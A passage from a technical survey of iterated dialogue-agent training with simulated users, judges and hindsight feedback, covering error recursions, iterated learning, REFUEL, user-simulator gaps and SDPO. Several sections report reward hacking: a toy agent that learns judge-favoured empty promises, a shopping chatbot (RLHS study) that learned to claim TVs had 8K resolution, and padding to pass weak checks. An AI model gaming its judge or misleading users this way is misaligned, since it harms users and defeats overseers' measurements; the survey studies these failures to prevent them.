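If the reference is instead the previous round's policy, the exponents add up as before. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive that *k* rounds with penalty β are equivalent to a single round with penalty β/k. Five rounds therefore constrain the policy only as much as one round with a fifth of the penalty. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats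 the choice of reference as a setting that controls how tightly training constrains the policy.

Real training often stops short of the maximum, so the truth may lie in between. One way to represent this, again as a derivation, is to charge β for distance from the original model and a second price η for distance from the previous round's policy. Let x_k be how far the log-odds of agreeing have moved from their original value, and b the judge's bias. Solving for the best policy gives

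x_{k+1} = (η·x_k + b)/(β + η).

This is the error recursion again, with γ = β/(β + η) and ν = b/(β + η). The drift settles at b/β, which is finite as long as there is a penalty for leaving the original model. The table shows the percentage of agreeable turns. For the last column, the first step is again 0.4 and γ is 0.3.

| Rounds completed | Warm start, no fixed reference | Restart, same score and data | Warm start, partly held to the original model |
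|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 33 |
| 3 | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| 5 | 65 | 27 | 43 |
| 10 | 93 | 27 | 48 |
| Limit | 100 | 27 | 49 |

The penalty holds back good changes as firmly as bad ones, so a fixed reference also limits improvement. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference during training improved results on a summarisation task. They suggest that resets lead the policy to regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the score, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. Letting the policy move further from its starting point can help when the judge is reliable on the outputs the policy then produces.

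### When each learner learns from the last

In both calculations so far, the error came from outside the agent. A loop can also drift because some patterns are easier for its models to learn than others. Researchers in language evolution study this with iterated learning, in which one person learns a language from examples, then produces new examples for the next learner.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the central result. Each learner has the same prior P(h), a probability for every hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. It receives data *d*, computes P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h)·P(h), draws a hypothesis at random with those probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. After enough learners, the probability that a learner holds *h* is P(h), regardless of what the first learner knew.

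The reason takes two lines. Suppose the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h)P(h), and the next learner chooses *h* with probability

Σ_d P(h | d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h)P(h) = P(h).

The prior is a fixed point. The chain reaches it from any start only if it can move from every hypothesis to every other one and isn't locked into a regular cycle. The proof also requires that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data.

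Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, where each learner hears a single example. The languages agree on half of all occasions, speakers slip 5 per cent of the time, and the prior favours the first language by 60 to 40. If *p* is the chance that a learner speaks the first language, their formulas give about 0.359 + 0.402·p for the next learner. This is the same error recursion, with γ near 0.6. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the chance of speaking the first rises to 36, 50 and then 56 per cent over the next three learners, and approaches 60.

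More data per learner slows convergence to the prior but doesn't change the long-run result. In a simulation with 260 possible languages, Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, gave each learner ten examples. Some languages dominated for hundreds of generations, but the long-run frequencies matched the prior. A dialogue loop with a large dataset might likewise look settled while still changing slowly.

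The outcome changes if learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. In the two-language case, the first language then ends up with 95 per cent of speakers, whether the prior favours it slightly, at 51 per cent, or strongly, at 94 per cent. This version may be closer to training a language model, since the usual training of neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, as Griffiths and Kalish note.

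### From human learners to language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models and adds a filter. After learning from its predecessor's output, each model attempts a task, which rules out hypotheses that fail. According to the paper's main proposition, after enough generations all the probability lies on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior (or another stationary point) among the hypotheses that pass. A filter can therefore exclude a bad habit, but the model's own leanings determine which of the permitted habits remains.

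The proposition looks too strong as an exact statement, since the favoured language in the two-language example stops at 95 per cent. It is more useful as a guide to the direction of change. Ren and colleagues assume that each generation passes on enough data, but they also note that too much data slows the process, because each learner then mostly copies the one before.

One experiment isolates a model's own bias fairly well. A language model repeatedly extended a list of acronyms, using its previous output as examples, with no training and no judge. Language models favour common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words grew over the rounds. When 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, the share reached 94 per cent by the end. When only 2 were common words, it reached 44 per cent. Feeding the model only uncommon examples limited the drift.

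The experiment closest to a dialogue loop concerns answer length. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) on an Anthropic dataset of conversations. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, a second language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the first model trained to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. Its answers became much longer than the starting model's, and longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They kept growing as the model's win rate against the starting model rose. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept helpfulness high, but a stricter instruction to be brief seriously reduced helpfulness.

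Ren and colleagues interpret this as amplification of a bias in the prior. A constant bias in the judge would explain this at least as well, because language models that rank answers are known to favour long ones, and the remedy that worked was an instruction to the judge. Training also continued from round to round, whereas the theory requires the learners to share a starting point. The experiment shows that length drifts in such a loop, but not how much of the drift comes from the agent and how much from the judge.

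In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) restarted from the same base model in each of ten generations and trained it on passages that the previous generation had written. One of their measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structure. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The theory of Ren and colleagues predicts steady amplification, so it doesn't account for this rise and fall. Discarding a random 30 per cent of passages made no difference, but keeping the 70 per cent that scored best on reading-comprehension and similar tasks held the measure at 0.48.

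The experiment used ordinary passages, not dialogue, and Guo and colleagues call the match with Bayesian theory a structural correspondence, not a proof. But the decline happened even with a restart in every generation, so the data alone were enough to pass it from one generation to the next. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have reported an improvement.

### Where a dialogue loop departs from the mathematics

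The error recursion assumes that γ and ν stay constant. A controller probably repairs the obvious mistakes first, leaving subtler ones that it is less able to detect. If γ starts at 0.3 and halves every round while ν stays at 0.06, an agent with 20 per cent bad turns still has 20 per cent after one round and looks stable, but the share rises to 38 per cent by the fifth round.

The reweighting formula can only raise or lower the probability of messages the agent might already send. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) therefore has to assume that the first model gives some probability to the best outputs. Hindsight regeneration relaxes that limit because the controller can introduce a turn the agent would never have written, but it can also introduce a new bad habit this way. The formula also treats the situations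 as fixed, whereas an agent that agrees more will have different conversations, where the judge's bias may be larger or smaller.

Iterated learning assumes one shared prior and no outside information. In a dialogue loop, the controller, the forward model, the judge and the agent may have different biases, and a warm start changes the agent's biases every round. Contact with real users also changes the fixed point, so the prior no longer determines it alone. In the two-language example, if half the learners heard a real speaker of the second language instead of the previous learner, the first language would settle at 45 per cent instead of 60.

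The judge may also change between rounds, for instance because developers retrain it on the agent's latest conversations. If its bias towards agreement starts at 0.4 and grows by a fifth each round, the warm-started agent agrees 83 per cent of the time after five rounds. The restarted agent, with its data unchanged, agrees only 36 per cent of the time, because it inherits the latest judge's bias rather than the sum of the biases from all five rounds. If the bias instead changes sign every round, the warm-started agent keeps alternating between 20 and 27 per cent.

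A changing judge also makes stored scores misleading, because conversations from different rounds are no longer scored on the same scale. In a related test, Chen and colleagues changed the best strategy in a game after ten rounds while the old lessons stayed in memory. Agents that re-evaluated their stored lessons under the new conditions switched to the new best strategy in 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 7.8 for agents that kept the old evaluations. A check that used only text had not detected the change after 20 rounds. The equivalent in dialogue would be to rescore every stored conversation whenever the judge changes, which would make the scores comparable but would not correct a bias in the new judge.

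## Simulated partners and simulated scores

The error recursion takes the amount of new error in each round as given. Much of that error comes from the simulated replies and the scores in conversations that never took place.

### How a conversation goes off course

In the invented support conversation, the agent asks what the quarrel was about and the forward model writes the user's answer. Suppose it makes her slightly more open than a real person would be. The agent responds to what she disclosed, and her next reply has to fit a conversation already more intimate than most real ones. The forward model was trained on few conversations like this, so its next reply will probably be even less realistic. By the tenth turn, each message may follow sensibly from the one before, although no real person would have ended up in that conversation.

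Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has a classic bound for this kind of error. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability at most ε per turn while the conversation still looks like the expert's. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, because it has no examples of what to do next. A first mistake at turn *t* of a conversation with *T* turns then spoils all the remaining turns, so the expected number of bad turns is at most

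ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2.

The upper limit on the average number of bad turns grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With ε = 0.02, a ten-turn conversation has at most 1.1 bad turns on average, and a twenty-turn conversation has at most 4.2. If the copy recovered immediately after every mistake, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, at first with the expert sometimes taking over, and the method records the situations that come up. The expert labels each one with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with at most *u* bad turns, the bound becomes u·T·ε, which grows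 only in proportion to the length. With u = 2, the conversation of twenty turns has at most 0.8 extra bad turns. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

In a dialogue loop, the hindsight controller can serve as the expert for the agent's turns because it can correct conversations the agent held. The partner's turns have no such expert, since someone would have to ask the user what she would have said at a point in the conversation she never reached.

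One way to stop errors building up on the partner's side is to generate each user message independently. In *TURNWISE* (2026), Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues did this from a single starting question and joined the messages into a conversation. Fine-tuning on 10,000 such conversations gave a win rate of 24.1 per cent against a fixed set of strong answers, compared with 20.7 for a mixture that included conversations a model had held with itself. With preference training, the gap narrowed to 39.1 against 38.7. The approach suits conversations in which the user asks a series of related questions, but it can't be used for counselling, where the agent has to learn from how the user reacts.

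### Training on the agent's own openings

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind DAgger to the agent's side of a dialogue. Its method, REFUEL, addresses covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use. An agent trained on recorded dialogues learns to continue conversations that another speaker began, but in use it has to continue its own.

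In each round, the current policy π_t talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that shared opening *s*, it writes two different replies, y and y′, and plays both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation, giving r and r′. Training then looks for a new policy π that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

(1/η)·[ln(π(y | s)/π_t(y | s)) − ln(π(y′ | s)/π_t(y′ | s))] = r − r′,

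where η sets the size of the step. If the first conversation ended better, its reply becomes more likely relative to the other. A single pair is noisy, but the average difference in reward equals the true difference in value between the two replies, as that simulator and reward model measure it.

Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to simulate the user. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's conversations with those of the original 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates as percentages. DPO and REBEL also learn from pairs of replies, and REBEL uses the same kind of regression as REFUEL.

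| Training method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, recorded openings | 57.4 | 51.6 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, recorded openings | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, own openings, last turn only | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, one round | 54.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The fairest test of the openings is to compare REFUEL against REBEL with recorded openings, because both optimise the outcome of the whole conversation. REFUEL is 3.7 points behind at the first turn and 4.8 ahead at the fifth, as one would expect if errors built up over a conversation. Each figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The second round's gain of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from noise.

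REFUEL also comes with a theorem that the shortfall from a better policy grows in proportion to the number of turns, as long as the current policy already sometimes reaches the same situations and writes the same replies as the better one. The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last one.

The same Llama model played the user in training and in testing, so the win rates can't show whether the agent learned to talk with people or with Llama. In a second experiment, the user's questions came from recorded conversations. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, but those users couldn't react to anything the agent wrote.

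### How simulated users differ from people

Chat models get little training in writing the user's side of a conversation. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested what 11 open models write in the user's turn by default. They gave each model a question, an answer and the marker that opens a user's turn, with no instruction to play a user. A second model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to something in the conversation. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 41.6 per cent for the smallest model to 96.8 per cent for the largest, but genuine follow-ups stayed at or below 1 per cent at every size when the models wrote their most probable continuation. More random sampling raised the figure to 22 per cent for one of them. Most often, the Qwen models repeated the original question.

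Someone who has just received a correct answer to a maths problem may have nothing to add, so a realistic follow-up rate would be well below 100 per cent. A forward model with instructions or fine-tuning should also do much better. Further training produced a more worrying result for a dialogue loop. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to be a more collaborative assistant, and its rate of genuine follow-ups on health conversations rose from 36.7 to 54.4 per cent, although nothing in the training targeted the user's turns. If a loop uses the agent as its own forward model, training the agent will also change the simulated user, and the change could be for the worse, although here it was an improvement.

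Models given full instructions still behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent. GPT-4o wrote short messages 1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people, and polite ones 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for people. Simulators also tended to supply all their details at once and blamed the agent less often. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The people were playing a role too, and customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

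Describing these differences to the simulator did not solve the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings made GPT-5-mini act more like a human in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between success rates with simulated and human users varied across 18 retail tasks, so a developer cannot correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Each group contained only three tasks, chosen by their results in five simulated runs, so chance accounts for some of the gap.

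The simulator also represented some people better than others. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4 per cent against 50.6. Training only on the simulator provides little pressure to close that gap.

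A simulator imitates a user more closely when it has a description of that particular person. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on maths problems or documents. In the maths task, people wrote 16 words per message, while a simulator prompted to reason before replying wrote 90. With a profile of how the real user wrote and behaved, the simulator wrote 24. The profile also raised the correlation between ratings from simulated and from real conversations, from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. The profiles came from finished conversations, which a hindsight pipeline also has, so a profile could give the forward model some of what the original conversation revealed about the person.

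### Ranking agents with simulated users

A loop could tolerate unrealistic simulated users if they still preferred the better of two agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this with six simulators and nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. They ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed and compared this ranking with one from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The best simulator followed the recipe of Dou and colleagues and reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. This means it put about six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. A simulator based on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users' overall behaviour more closely but reached only 0.44, or about ten wrong pairs.

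A simulator can miss a large difference between two results. In one example, a user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files. Another delivered only text to paste into a separate image generator, leaving the workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Training on that reaction would not teach the agent to make the images.

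Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten defects into simulators, for example by telling them to approve broken work. Four earlier test suites detected six, five, six and none of the defects. All four missed a simulator that favoured one agent. On one suite, simulators that approved broken work scored higher than sound ones almost every time. The team's new suite detected all ten defects, but they had chosen both the defects and the tests.

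Detecting a defect on average is easier than identifying the individual conversations it has damaged. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues set a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the damaged conversations, their best measure kept only 10 per cent of the sound simulated ones. Filtering training data this strictly would discard most of the sound conversations.

### When the score rises and quality falls

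An imperfect judge can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose the support agent can send three kinds of message at some point in a conversation. It gives early advice 70 per cent of the time, asks a good question 29 per cent of the time, and promises that everything will soon be fine 1 per cent of the time. The advice is worth 1 to the user, the question 2 and the promise 0. The judge scores the advice and the question correctly but gives the promise a 3. With a warm start and no fixed reference model, each round multiplies a message's probability by exp(score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

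| Rounds | Promises (per cent) | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 38 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 64 | 2.63 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 83 | 2.83 | 0.33 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts from advice to questions, which the judge ranks correctly, and promises are too rare to matter. Once questions are common, the only way to raise the score further is to make more promises. A penalty for moving away from the original model can hold the policy at one of the early rows, but the judge's score doesn't show which row is best. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

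The experiments by Gao and colleagues show a mild sign of this. Among seven agents trained on one dataset, the agent with the highest reward-model score (0.93) won 70.4 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. REFUEL scored 0.87 but won 79.6 per cent. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, so this shows only that the two measures rank different agents first.

Compared with the human ratings that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected, GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the agent as far more human-like, overestimated how willing people would be to use it again, and was slightly too strict about whether it had completed the task. An automatic check of the final database was no better a substitute for human ratings, since people considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, on the conversations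 of Dou and colleagues, trained simulators agreed with human ratings better than prompted ones did at every model size tested.

### Scoring an answer by its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how far a score can diverge from true quality. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks a required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

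When a simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended, training raised satisfaction steadily while utility fell below zero. Unlike in the example above, utility did not improve at first. The chatbot learned to claim, for instance, that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues propose an alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). The simulated customer makes a decision, a model reveals whether the product meets the requirement, and the customer judges the conversation only after seeing the result. With RLHS, satisfaction and utility rose together.

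They then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person asked about features or prices, received a reply that one of the chatbots had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. People rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
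| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The differences after the outcome are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence than most results on simulated training, because real people made the decisions and an objective measure confirmed their ratings.

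RLHS and hindsight regeneration both simulate what happens next, but they differ in where the outcome comes from. Liang and colleagues argue that the outcome model should not take the chatbot's words as input. That model may be wrong about a television, but the chatbot can't gain by misleading it. In hindsight regeneration, the simulated partner responds to the agent's words. If the agent invents a child the charity saved, the simulated donor may well believe the story and give more.

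A charity loop could use the remedy by giving the judge a list of facts about the charity and having it penalise false claims. Counselling has no comparable list, because the outcome that matters is how the person feels afterwards.

### When the policy is its own judge

A model that judges its own messages may prefer those it was already likely to write. The effect on a loop is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose the judge's score is c·log π(a | s), so that a more probable message scores higher whatever its quality. The update from the earlier sections then gives

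π_{k+1} ∝ π_k · exp(α·c·log π_k) = π_k^(1 + αc).

Each round raises the probabilities to a power above 1, which makes the most likely message even more likely. For example, if two equally good messages start with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and αc = 0.5, the first message reaches 96 per cent after five rounds. If the judge is instead a frozen copy of the original model, the first message reaches 81 per cent by then. Updating the judge along with the policy speeds up the loss of variety, and in both cases the loop converges on one message without any evidence that it is better.

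Real judges don't follow this formula exactly, and the preference may be weak. Dou and colleagues checked five models as raters of written documents and found no sign that any favoured its own work. But nobody had trained those models against their own ratings, and the check could have missed a small preference.

Retraining the judge can also help if people supply the new ratings. In the example with promises, a few dozen of the agent's messages sampled after the second round would include several promises, and human ratings of them would reveal the judge's mistake. Before the first round, when promises made up 1 per cent of messages, a sample of that size would probably have contained none.

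### What a second round can repair

A second round gives the hindsight controller conversations that the agent led, so the controller can correct mistakes that the original human speakers never made. It can detect from the transcript when the agent ignores an answer, repeats a question or contradicts itself. New continuations also reduce the effect of a single lucky reply from the forward model.

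Sampling more continuations does not correct a fault that all of them share, such as a simulated user who nearly always opens up after a question. Fine-tuning the forward model on its own earlier replies would give it more examples of the same fault. A second simulator from a different developer might give different replies and reveal the fault, but many of the simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested were too cooperative in similar ways.

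New conversations with people would reveal much of this, because an agent that relied on users to volunteer everything would start to fail. But these conversations would not reveal harm that appears only after they end. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people rated the misleading chatbot and the honest one nearly the same until they found out what they had bought.

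## Using the real user's next message as hindsight

Some methods train on what a real user wrote after the agent's message instead of simulating the user's reply. This avoids simulation errors, but the user reacted only to the message the agent actually sent, so we don't know how they would have responded to a better one.

### Comparing the model with and without the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model as its own teacher. Let s be the conversation so far, y the assistant's message and o the user's next message. They show the model the same conversation again, this time with o in the prompt and an instruction to let this future message guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates how probable each token of the old one is. For the token y_i, the training signal is

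A_i = log [π(y_i | s, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | s, y_<i)],

where y_<i stands for the tokens of y that come before it. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in the prompt, the model is less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of the comma fell from 60 to 6 per cent, say, the comma's signal would be log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, while the signal for "YES" could stay near zero. A single score for the whole message could not show that the fault lies in what follows "YES".

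Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They also write it as a loss to minimise:

L = Σ_i KL(π(· | s, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | s, o, y_<i)).

The bar marks the teacher, which stays fixed during an update. After the update, the new weights are used for both the student and the teacher. This form of KL, with the student's distribution first, is called reverse KL.

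SDPO needs neither a forward model nor a separate judge, so the main remaining source of error is how the model interprets the user's message. The invented user's parting "ok, thanks" would probably have reinforced the premature advice. If she had left without replying, SDPO would have had no message to learn from.

Many messages also have little to do with the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the signal for 24 interactions and found that it was close to zero, though sometimes slightly positive, when the user changed the subject. Even a slightly positive signal may be too high, because Jin and colleagues found in the *ThoughtTrace* data that users mostly kept building on the task regardless of their private reaction to the last answer.

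### Results from logged conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, which contains about 3 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The selection favours conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 user reactions. They also trained the larger model on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

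| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

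AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare answers, IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

The smaller model made the clearest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting follow-ups. They chose the learning rate by trying several values on the smaller model, which may have favoured it. The larger model improved on every test when trained on the selected conversations, but its gains shrank with the random sample, and it lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. Without error margins for these scores, differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

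GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in the data. The model did not improve by copying them, since ordinary fine-tuning on them cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The users were therefore reacting to other models' answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues went through the fixed data twice and never collected reactions to the trained model, so the experiment covers one round.

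### Many updates with a simulated user

For longer runs, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the real users with simulated ones. In the first run, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and Qwen3-4B wrote them. The trained model won more than 85 per cent of comparisons with the original after 50 interactions, or about three updates, and more than 95 per cent after 200. Putting the user's preferences in the original model's prompt worked about as well as training.

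After 250 interactions, they reversed the user's preference, for example to detailed and professional text. The model soon switched to the new style. This is useful evidence about drift because a habit learned over some 16 updates was still easy to undo when the user's reactions changed.

In the longest run, Qwen3-8B was exposed to three user preferences in sequence over 1,500 interactions, 500 for each. The user profiles included a dislike of emojis, of filler praise, and of long lists and heavy formatting. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. These preferences were compatible, so the run doesn't show what happens when preferences conflict.

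The simulated users were also far more helpful than real ones. Their instructions were to comment briefly on the assistant's style and nothing else. The judge received the same profile, with an instruction to ignore factual correctness. In the longest run, Claude Haiku 4.5 played both user and judge. The win rates therefore show that the model learned to satisfy one consistent critic, and they could have stayed high even if its answers had become less accurate.

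In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) reran this kind of self-distillation on three models for 250 interactions, again with a simulated user. Average win rates against the original models were between 84.5 and 89.0 per cent, but performance declined in the later interactions. Keeping an explicit, revisable list of the user's likely preferences made learning more stable. The decline may have come from the growing conversation history in the prompt rather than from the repeated updates.

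### Writing out a better answer

A model can also use the follow-up to write a new answer, which is closer to what a hindsight controller does. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The researchers classified 26.5 per cent of user messages in WildChat as new attempts at the same request with some feedback. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model revised the answer that had prompted each of these messages and was then trained to prefer the revision to the original.

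The main test compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in held-out conversations. OpenAI's o3 judged which answer the particular user would prefer. The model's win rate rose from 32.5 to 52.0 per cent, and to 54.9 per cent when it also received a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. In a small human study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6 per cent of the time.

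RLHI also trained one model on new answers generated without the user's feedback, a comparison missing from the charity and counselling experiments. That model reached 46.3 per cent, so 13.8 points of the 19.5-point gain did not depend on hindsight. The other 5.7 points may not all come from hindsight, because the comparison model wasn't given the old answer either. On Arena-Hard the difference was 1.2 points, 51.2 against 50.0. Most of the improvement on these tests seems to have come from generating and selecting better answers.

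RLHI used a reward model to discard any revision that scored below the original, and a second filter to remove low-quality data. This filtering mattered a great deal. Without it, the gain on the user-based test was only 2.5 points. RLHI therefore reintroduces a judge, whose bias could accumulate over rounds.

The experiment with private notes in *ThoughtTrace* used the same approach. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for writing style, revisions guided by the notes still led those guided by users' messages by 4.5 points. This suggests that some useful information never appears in the transcript, so more rounds of training on messages alone wouldn't recover it.

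Both *ThoughtTrace* and RLHI ran a single round on fixed data. Jin, Xu and colleagues expect large gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they leave this for future work.

### Adding a score and limiting the update

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from the user's next message. A judge uses the message to score the agent's answer as 1, 0 or −1, which most messages make possible. Some messages also contain a useful correction, which the judge turns into a short hint. The model then learns from the probabilities it assigns when the hint is in its prompt, much as in SDPO.

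Two further steps keep the hints from changing the model too abruptly. The judge writes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. The system also limits the difference in log-probability for each token, to between −1 and 1 in the experiments with personal agents. With that limit, a complaint that made a token 100 times less likely would count as making it only about 2.7 times less likely.

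Simulated users tested the system in three roles: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The model trained after every 16 samples. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions it needed before its first answer suited the user three times in a row. With all three users sharing one model, the full method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for the score alone and 29.7 for the hints alone.

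This experiment trains the model repeatedly, for at most 72 sessions per run, but it measures how soon the model first succeeds and doesn't show whether the model stayed good afterwards. The success criteria were also simple. The teaching assistant rejected any grading response under 100 tokens, so padding would have helped, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!" whether or not the student had earned them.

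A limit on each update does not limit the total change, and the same is true of a KL penalty measured from the previous round's model. In a separate experiment with software tools, Wang and colleagues report that answers kept getting longer when checks on the final result were too weak. Without a cap on the log-probability differences, half of the answers reached the length limit by the end, and with the cap, a fifth still did.

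None of these studies repeatedly trained an agent on real people's reactions to its own latest answers. The experiments with real users' reactions trained for one round on stored conversations, and the experiments with repeated updates used simulated users.

### Why imagined replies add no information

If the agent wrote the user's next message itself, SDPO could run without any users. In an idealised case, this teaches the model nothing. Suppose the model draws a message y from its policy, then draws a reply o from its own beliefs p(o | s, y) about how the user would respond. Suppose also that the teacher uses those same beliefs and updates on the reply exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

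π(y | s, o) = π(y | s) · p(o | s, y) / p(o | s),

where p(o | s) = Σ_y π(y | s) · p(o | s, y) is how often the model expects to see reply o overall. Averaging the teacher's distribution over the imagined replies gives

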